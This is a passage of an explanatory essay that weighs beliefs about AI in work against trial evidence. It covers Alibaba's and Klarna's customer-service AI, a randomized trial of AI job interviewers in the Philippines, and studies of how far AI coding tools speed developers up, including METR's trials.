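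The AI handled 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without a person. Wang and colleagues compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone:

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who returned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Algorithm handed over a problem too hard for the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
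| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

(The paper treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages and so gives a saving of 64.6% for the chats that the AI finished alone. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to contact support again than customers who had talked to a person, so the AI probably solved their problems about as often. They still gave it much lower ratings, and Wang and colleagues think its communication style was the reason. Whether a company considers the AI a success would therefore depend on whether it looks only at repeat contacts or also at ratings.

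Frustrated customers were the hardest to help, even after a person took over. The algorithm usually handed their chats over late, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers who took over these chats sent fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions than those who took over technical problems, but showed about as much empathy. They may have tried less hard because they thought it was too late to satisfy the customer.

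But this comparison is not randomized, and it probably makes the AI look worse than it was. The algorithm picked these chats because the customer was unhappy. The matched chats involved similar customers and problems, but many of those customers may never have become upset. Some of the 0.93-point gap would exist even if a person had handled every chat from the start.

The supervising workers also switched away less often from customers with non-standard problems. Their ratings in those chats rose by 0.09 points, perhaps because the AI had reduced their workload. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no clear change in quality. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

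### Klarna's claims and its return to human agents

Klarna let AI handle a much larger share of its chats, but the published results come from the company itself. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*). According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and needed less than two minutes instead of 11. The company expected a $40 million financial benefit (Fortune, 2024).

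Klarna also said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, which is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people serving one customer at a time. If each person serves three or four customers at once, about 700 are enough. But 700 is the number of agents needed to handle that many chats, not the number of people who lost their jobs.

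The claims about quality are weaker evidence. If customers with simple questions stay with the AI and those with difficult ones go on to a person, the AI will get good ratings even if it is worse at the same work. Alibaba avoided this problem by randomly assigning workers to the two groups.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). The remark included no measurement, but it deserves some weight because it was embarrassing for the company. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. Siemiatkowski hoped these recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna still employed through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

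Many headlines presented this as a failure of Klarna's AI. Siemiatkowski said they were wrong and that AI was getting more of the work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Klarna had changed its policy on customers' access to human agents but kept the AI. CX Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries.

If Klarna had 3,000 outside agents and the AI did the work of 700 more, the AI was doing only about a fifth of the total work. The exact share is uncertain because Klarna's "few thousand" is vague and some agents may have worked part-time or on other tasks. Still, the AI could handle two-thirds of the chats and do a much smaller share of the work if it got the short, simple ones.

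By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that the AI did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In July 2026, CX Today described a mixed system in which AI handles routine requests and people handle complex or sensitive ones. Klarna has since expanded its use of AI outside its support department, opening a waiting list in November for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for customers, which it announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

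### Which belief failed?

The belief that upset customers need a person was partly wrong by 2021, because AI could already suggest replies that led to friendlier conversations. But the Alibaba trial supports that belief for AI that worked alone in 2024. People who took over late did not rescue the situation either, so it is more accurate to say that upset customers need a person early. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is poor evidence of how well it could handle an angry customer in late 2026.

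The belief that chatbots could replace most agents was premature. In 2024, Alibaba's AI finished about a third of the chats in a category that made up 5.8% of all chats, so it finished roughly 2% of the total. Klarna's share was far higher, at two-thirds, but it comes from a different mix of questions and has no comparable measure of quality.

AI saved time, so people who thought support was too personal for it to help were wrong. But the savings were much smaller than would be needed to replace most agents. Output per hour rose by 15% at the American software firm, while chats became 1% shorter in Alibaba's first trial and 3% shorter in its second. A company can also spend much of what it saves on the technology. In March 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2028 more than half of customer service organizations would double their technology spending without an equivalent cut in staff.

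Klarna and Alibaba both use AI to deal with customers directly, so people who expected companies to keep AI away from customers were wrong. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was also too confident in AI, since the company now promises that customers can always reach a person. Companies have mostly combined AI with human agents, which fits neither belief.

Most agents had not lost their jobs to AI by the end of 2025. In a Gartner survey published that December, only 20% of customer service leaders reported AI-driven staff cuts. In April 2026, Gartner found that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. The second figure includes planned layoffs, so the two figures don't show an increase.

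Layoff counts also miss jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave. In the April survey, 63% of leaders said they were gradually reducing frontline staff this way. Support teams can still shrink quickly, because 60% of agents leave each year, according to industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. At that rate, a center with 100 agents that stopped hiring would have 40 left after a year without laying anyone off.

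## Were recruiters right that AI would interview applicants less well?

Call centers have to interview applicants constantly because so many agents leave, and some now use AI to conduct the interviews. Duckworth's AI experts had thought machines could not yet hire staff. Recruiters at one large firm also expected AI to interview worse than they did, and a randomized trial at the same firm tested whether they were right.

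### The trial and the forecasts

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. From March to June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. It randomly assigned 60% of the 67,056 eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 20% to a human recruiter, and 20% to a choice between the two.

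The AI interviewed applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was an AI. The AI and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, previous jobs and expected pay, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

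After the trial, the firm asked its recruiters what they expected the results to be, and 173 of them answered.

| Compared with human interviews | Recruiters' forecasts for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the interview | 61% expected it to be lower | More topics covered, but a less natural conversation |
| Job offers | 36% lower, 49% equal, 15% higher | 12% higher |
| Retention | 48% lower, 39% equal, 13% higher | 17% higher after one month, among all applicants |

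The percentages in the last column are relative changes in small numbers. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

With AI interviews, 18% more applicants started the job. In their 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel again report 12% more offers, more job starts and better retention, and add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. In Chicago Booth Review's November 2026 video *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian said the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

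The 17% gain came entirely from the steps before workers started the job, since 82% of those who started in both groups were still employed a month later. More applicants got offers, and more of those who accepted turned up, passed the final checks and began work. The second difference is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between applicants who had the same recruiter.

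This affects how the forecasts are scored because the survey asked how long applicants with job offers would stay. Recruiters who answered "equal" were right about the first month of work. The 48% who expected AI-interviewed applicants to leave sooner were wrong under any interpretation.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to sort the transcripts for 34,109 applications. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The median was nine topics for the AI and five for the recruiters.

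One reason is that recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early, for example when an applicant lived too far away, while the AI ended only 7% early. Stopping early saves time if the applicant really is unsuitable, but an applicant whom a recruiter would have turned away after two minutes could finish an AI interview, take the test and perhaps get an offer. Interviews that covered at least eight topics and ended normally were only slightly more common with the AI (42% compared with 39%).

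Applicants also spoke differently to the AI. In the recruiters' interviews, offers were more likely when the conversation had many exchanges, a rich vocabulary and detailed sentences. Offers were less likely when the applicant asked many questions or often gave short signals of attention such as "okay" and "got it". The features associated with offers were more common in the AI's interviews, and the others were less common, although Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that humans were slightly better at drawing out complex sentences.

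The revised paper's main explanation is consistency. Recruiters get tired, run short of time and drift from the interview guide, so two similar applicants may have quite different interviews. The AI varied less while still responding to each applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of a January 2026 draft, reports that the AI scored 0.59 for how closely its questions matched the guide, while the recruiters scored 0.43.

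None of this proves that the AI's interviews revealed who would be good at the job. The features of speech were chosen because they predict recruiters' offers, and recruiters can misjudge applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

Recruiters may also have been more lenient toward applicants they hadn't spoken to. For applicants who came to a recruitment center in person, recruiters gave interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 when the AI conducted them and 1.90 when a human did. The whole difference came from recruiters giving the AI interviews fewer of the lowest scores, not more of the highest. Yet applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the English test.

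If recruiters had lowered their standards a lot, the people they hired should have been worse, but neither retention nor productivity suggests this. A small drop in standards would be hard to detect, because only about ten of the 66 people who started per 1,000 applicants were additional hires. Those ten could have been somewhat weaker than the rest without noticeably changing the average.

### What the AI did worse

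The AI system crashed or stopped responding in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. Voice systems have improved since spring 2025, so crashes are probably less common now.

Applicants who answered a survey found conversation with the AI less natural than with a recruiter. They rated their comfort, their stress and the follow-up questions about the same for both, and were just as willing to recommend the firm. About 3% felt the AI had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% for human recruiters. But only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and the 6% represents about 20 people.

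Offers also took longer to arrive after AI interviews. Among people who applied online and eventually started work, the AI made contact sooner, after a median of 0.3 days instead of 0.5, but the offer then took another 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 after a human interview. A recruiter can decide quickly after speaking with an applicant, while a recording of an AI interview may wait until someone has time to review it. The median time from application to first day of work was 22 days with AI and 19 without, though this difference could be due to chance. These figures measure elapsed time, so they don't show that recruiters spent longer on each review.

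The savings were uncertain too. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would break even after 8,475 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. The estimate relies on another vendor's public prices and leaves out any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they did not conduct.

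### Did applicants really prefer the AI?

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. The two options also differed in scheduling, since the AI could call whenever the applicant liked, while a human interview depended on the recruiter's schedule. The AI also called applicants who didn't respond to the invitation, and explained how it worked before asking whom they preferred. Among applicants who came to a recruitment center, where a recruiter asked the question in person, 69% picked the AI.

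Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a human, so a company that offers the choice may learn something about applicants from which one they choose. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes further work on this by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi.

People may also accept an AI that asks the questions but not one that makes the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had respondents choose between hypothetical hiring processes, some run by AI alone and some with human involvement. Of the 1,911 who saw both kinds, 77% chose those with human involvement more often. Each person made only eight choices, so the figure is rough.

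Acceptance may also depend on how badly someone needs the job. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have work are avoiding employers that use AI interviews. The Philippine trial could miss this effect if those people never applied.

### How wrong were the recruiters?

Of the 173 recruiters who answered, 133 had already evaluated AI interviews, and 98 had evaluated applicants in the trial. Most were therefore judging a technology they had already seen in use, which makes their errors more surprising. Among the 61 recruiters who had reviewed at least 25 applicants from each group, 69% had made offers to a larger share of the AI's applicants than of their own, a result that only 15% of the recruiters in the survey expected.

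But a recruiter could hardly have noticed the difference at work. The median recruiter handled 121 applications, which at the trial's proportions means about 73 with the AI and 24 with a human. At the average rates, the AI interviews would lead to seven offers and the human ones to two, which is too few to detect a 12% difference. A crashed interview or an applicant who refuses to talk to a machine, by contrast, is easy to remember. The 49% who predicted equal offers were wrong by only one offer per hundred applicants.

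The recruiters also had reasons to hope that the AI would do badly. In the same survey, 68% expected AI to have a major impact on them personally, and only 12% expected that impact to be mostly good. Among applicants, 47% expected it to be good. This may have made the recruiters' forecasts more pessimistic, although employees answering their employer's survey could also feel pressure to praise its new system. There is no sign that the recruiters sabotaged the AI, since they gave the applicants it interviewed better scores and more offers. But they trusted its interviews less, giving the interview score less weight and the English test more weight than when they had done the interview themselves.

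The researchers also had ties to the firm. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG (its "Chief AI Economist") and renewed a research partnership with it. PSG had no part in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their main outcomes before the trial, which limited their freedom to pick the results they liked.

The jobs suited AI unusually well because the interviews were short, many questions only checked facts, and recruiters were deciding whether each applicant was good enough rather than choosing the best of a few finalists. Jabarian himself cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best for high-volume, structured roles. These results don't show that a recruiter would be wrong to believe AI would be worse at interviewing a future head of finance.

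The trial also compared the AI with recruiters conducting their normal interviews, in which they often strayed from the guide. It therefore doesn't show that the AI would beat recruiters who followed the guide closely. Still, most of the recruiters thought their normal interviews were better than the AI's.

Recruiters still judged every applicant, and the AI's recordings gave them more to review. By contrast, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that many employers now have applicants answer questions online without an interviewer and use AI to assess the answers. AI's success at asking questions is weak evidence that it can also judge the answers well.

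### Other trials of AI interviews

A second large trial also favored AI, but it compared AI interviews with résumé screening. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to two hiring processes. In one, recruiters selected finalists from résumés. In the other, an AI interviewed applicants first, and recruiters used its reports. Human interviewers then met 35 finalists from each process without knowing which process had selected them. They passed 54% of the AI group (about 19 people) and 34% of the résumé group (about 12).

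With so few finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 percentage points. The trial compared the AI interview with reading résumés, so it suggests that an interview is more useful than a résumé, which most recruiters would already have agreed with. Only 24% of those invited to the AI interview completed it. Two of the researchers worked for micro1, which makes the interviewing system.

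Aka and colleagues compared 575 interviews by the AI with 575 by humans for similar jobs. Human raters and a language model judged that the AI asked better technical questions and that its conversations flowed much more smoothly. Because applicants were not randomly assigned to the two sets, some of the difference may come from the applicants or the jobs.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI can recognize exaggeration. Aka and colleagues checked 720 candidates and found that 21% had claimed proficiency in at least one required technology that the AI then rated as unfamiliar to them. That counts as detecting exaggeration only if the AI's rating was correct. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study in which first-round AI interviews saved time and money but changed how candidates behaved, and the AI could not tell when candidates were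 exaggerating their qualifications.

Employers are adopting AI interviewing without waiting for more trials. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, July 2026) described it as one of the fastest-growing categories of workplace technology.

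## Do software developers know how much AI speeds them up?

Unlike the recruiters, who expected too little of AI, software developers have more often overestimated how much time it saves them. They ought to be good judges, because many of them use AI every day and can test the code it writes. Until 2025, the available trials also supported their belief that AI makes them much faster.

### Early trials found large gains

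In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had 95 freelance programmers write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a file and returns the file (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as someone types. A program counted as finished when it passed 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking over two and a half hours.

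In each group, 35 people finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a saving of 56%. With so few people, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

The programmers who used Copilot guessed, on average, that it raised their productivity by 35%, but finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means they got more than twice as much done per hour. The programmers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average guess, so using the tool apparently taught the others little about how much faster it made them.

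A toy web server is close to an ideal task for AI because it is small, many similar programs exist for a model to learn from, and the new code doesn't have to fit into a larger product. No colleague had to approve or maintain the code, and Peng and colleagues did not measure its quality. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis and colleagues, 2024) reports a later company trial, which also used a set task and found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

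Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead. They pooled three trials from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before giving it to the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who adopted Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews) per week.

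The margin of error for the combined gain runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had also abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That trial found a 39% drop in pull requests, though the estimate was very uncertain, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

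Counts of output can rise without anyone getting more done. A developer who splits one change into two completes twice as many pull requests, and AI may encourage this. It may also write longer code that does the same thing. Cui and colleagues argue that each company has its own conventions about how much goes into a pull request, so the typical size should stay fairly stable. Their evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the changes, but at Accenture the share of compilation attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

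### METR's trial on real tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial that used neither toy tasks nor counts of output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the trial the first independent randomized one among the studies it covers.

For this trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects had more than a million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

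1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, ideally of no more than two hours each.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. METR decided by a simulated coin flip whether the developer could use AI for that task.
4. The developer did the task while recording the screen. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help.
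5. The developer submitted the code for the project's usual review, made any corrections, and reported the total time spent working.

The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code could not make AI look better. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models when most of the work took place.

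The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. AI slowed them down. The table compares this result with four sets of beliefs, and shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with AI according to each.

| | Time change | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 |
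| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter | 80 |
| Measured | 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39% longer) | 119 (102 to 139) |

None of the 54 machine learning experts predicted a slowdown, even though they had read a detailed description of the trial and METR had offered them money for accurate forecasts. The developers' forecasts were less wrong, but they learned almost nothing from doing the work. After an average of 15 tasks each, they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

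The 19% is an adjusted figure. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly bigger. Before the coin flips, the developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The time change is e^*b* − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.17.

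The developers could generally predict which tasks would take long. They also had a fair idea of where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the biggest savings, and it slowed them down most where they forecast the smallest. But they were wrong about AI's overall effect on their speed, which is what matters for deciding whether to use it at all.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

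Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed that it was slowing them down, but they kept using it because they believed that it saved time. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown.

The developers also knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of tasks than on unfamiliar ones. One developer estimated that AI had saved him three hours the first time he tried to use a feature of the version-control software Git, but another thought AI could never beat him in the specialized part of the code he maintained.

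The size of the projects made the work harder for AI, which sometimes changed the wrong part of a file. Its output was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In screen recordings of work with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

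Finally, much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down. One said he knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but the model had no access to that information. The customer support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had an advantage because it was trained on the firm's own chats.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for these five and against six others, and could not tell whether the remaining nine contributed. They caution that these explanations are speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each group for firm conclusions.

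Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, wrote an account of his work on jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser. He did nine of his tasks with AI and ten without. The AI's tests did not match the style of the existing ones, even though it had many examples to copy, and it got stuck on jobs as simple as putting file names in alphabetical order. It once kept giving him arguments for adding a constant that the official web standard did not contain. Denicola found some repetitive work more fun with AI, because getting it to do everything by itself became a kind of game, but he doubted that this was faster.

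His account suggests that developers may mistake easier or more enjoyable work for faster work. Other developers disagreed about whether AI reduced their effort, so this can't be the whole explanation. But 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps because it offered them something other than speed.

### Objections to the trial

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown did not shrink during the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings count against many readers' suspicion that the developers were slower because they didn't know how to use the tools. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which could mean that the skill takes a long time to learn, but one person is weak evidence. Denicola thought METR's short training was enough.

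Another objection is that the result could be a fluke. The range of plausible values, from 2% to 39% slower, only just excludes no effect. The calculation also treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 people, so the real uncertainty may be larger. But three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and other analyses of the data gave similar results.

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had made no difference, developers who thought it saved them 20% of their time would still have been badly wrong.

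The developers' self-reported working times could have been inaccurate, so Becker and colleagues compared them with the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports.

The developers may have done more work per task when they used AI, and this explanation for the slowdown is harder to rule out. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, although this difference could be due to chance. If the additional code improved the product, some of the extra time was well spent. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

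Becker and colleagues agree with critics that the result doesn't apply to all programming. People may well save time when they start a new project or work on unfamiliar code. The researchers also warned that better AI could soon speed up even the developers they studied, and the tools did improve quickly. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, that length was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

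### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began another experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The experiment included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

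| | Time change with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR said that the data were too compromised to give a reliable answer, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*, but posts soon appeared online claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

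The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept these conditions.

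Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI but only two with it. Suppose he has one such task and ten ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. If he submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial measures a 5% saving. If he submits all 11, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21, a saving of almost half.

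This example probably exaggerates the problem, because METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) reanalyzed the published data and found an overall saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Nobody can calculate the saving on tasks that developers didn't submit, but TFD got a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the data was missing and that AI helped more in that half. This is a rough guess, and TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor AI.

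Other problems make the measurement less precise. Some developers worked on something else while AI agents did a task, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their code differed depending on whether they had used AI.

The experiment still helps show which way the effect has moved. By a rough calculation from the two ranges, a difference as large as that between 19% slower and 18% faster would arise by chance only about once in 40 times if nothing had changed since early 2025. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the 16 developers came back, and they worked on different tasks. But most of the selection made the time savings look smaller, so AI probably helped more than these figures suggest. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers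 up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

This problem will affect trials of any tool that people rely on. It appeared earlier, in a milder form, at Microsoft, which ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group were asking for the tool. METR has considered shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI, but then even more developers might refuse.

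Another solution is to recruit people who don't use the tool yet. In March 2026, Anthropic began giving its coding agent, Claude Code, to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not adopted such agents. After six months, they had started 14% more research projects than the comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Research takes a long time, so more papers may follow. The trial is weak evidence about professional developers, and people who have avoided coding agents may benefit less from them than early users do.

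### How much faster do developers feel now?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent felt they worked three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

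These answers can both be honest, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time each pull request takes. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, so the engineer does it 33% faster. But if the engineer still spends four hours on pull requests, they write eight instead of four, and that day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI. By that measure, the engineer is 50% faster.

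The increase in value is between 33% and 50%, as long as the engineer divides the time sensibly. The gap between these figures would grow if AI made pull requests much faster. In METR's example where they become five times as fast, the same day's work can count as a gain of 67%, 124% or 200%, depending on whether one measures the old tasks, the value or the new tasks. People who think of their current tasks when they answer a survey will therefore tend to give the highest figure. Some of those tasks they would not have done without AI, such as making an attractive dashboard for data that only they will look at.

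METR had a language model examine 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the employee. But one employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about 47% of the estimated time was for work that would not have been done without AI. METR regards the speedup estimates as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain. The employee with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once, which a trial of one task at a time can't capture.

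The survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusually strong views about AI. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported that their work was at least ten times as valuable with AI. It could inspect the public results for two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks they most likely lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, but it may instead be that AI helps less with the work they do. METR has also become more wary of other people's estimates. In its review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because it had found in earlier research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

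Evidence that doesn't depend on developers' impressions also suggests a gain, although its size is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

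### A belief that was wrong in 2025 and probably right in 2026

Developers who said in spring 2025 that AI was saving them time on large projects they knew well were probably wrong, but by early 2026 the same statement was probably right. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. Their estimate was close to the 18% saving that METR later measured for those who came back, but it wasn't a prediction, because they were describing the tools they had just used.

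Looking back at March 2025, the median respondent to the 2026 survey said AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The developers in the trial had felt a gain of about that size at the time. The survey respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so some of them may have been right. Still, another year of experience had not led them to doubt that AI was helping them back then.

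Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. The freelancers who built the toy server guessed a gain of 35% when the real one was far larger, while METR's developers thought they were saving time when they were losing it. Both groups believed AI had sped them up moderately. These are only two studies, and METR knows of no field experiment besides its own that measured both perceived and actual speed for the same people.

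The slowdown finding is as easy to misuse as the developers' optimism. A manager who read about it in July 2025 and concluded that AI doesn't help experienced programmers would have relied on a sound result about tools that were already going out of date.

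## Did faster coding lead to more finished software?

Developers may be right that AI saves them time on a task but still be wrong about how much more their team will deliver. Before customers can use new code, somebody has to decide what it should do, review it, test it and release it. The best-known forecast about AI and programming was only about writing code.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

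On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or between June 10 and September 10, 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) that week omitted the "may".

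Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. If a developer accepts a line from an AI tool and then rewrites half of it, the line could be counted as the developer's or the tool's. The forecast can therefore be right for some companies and wrong for others.

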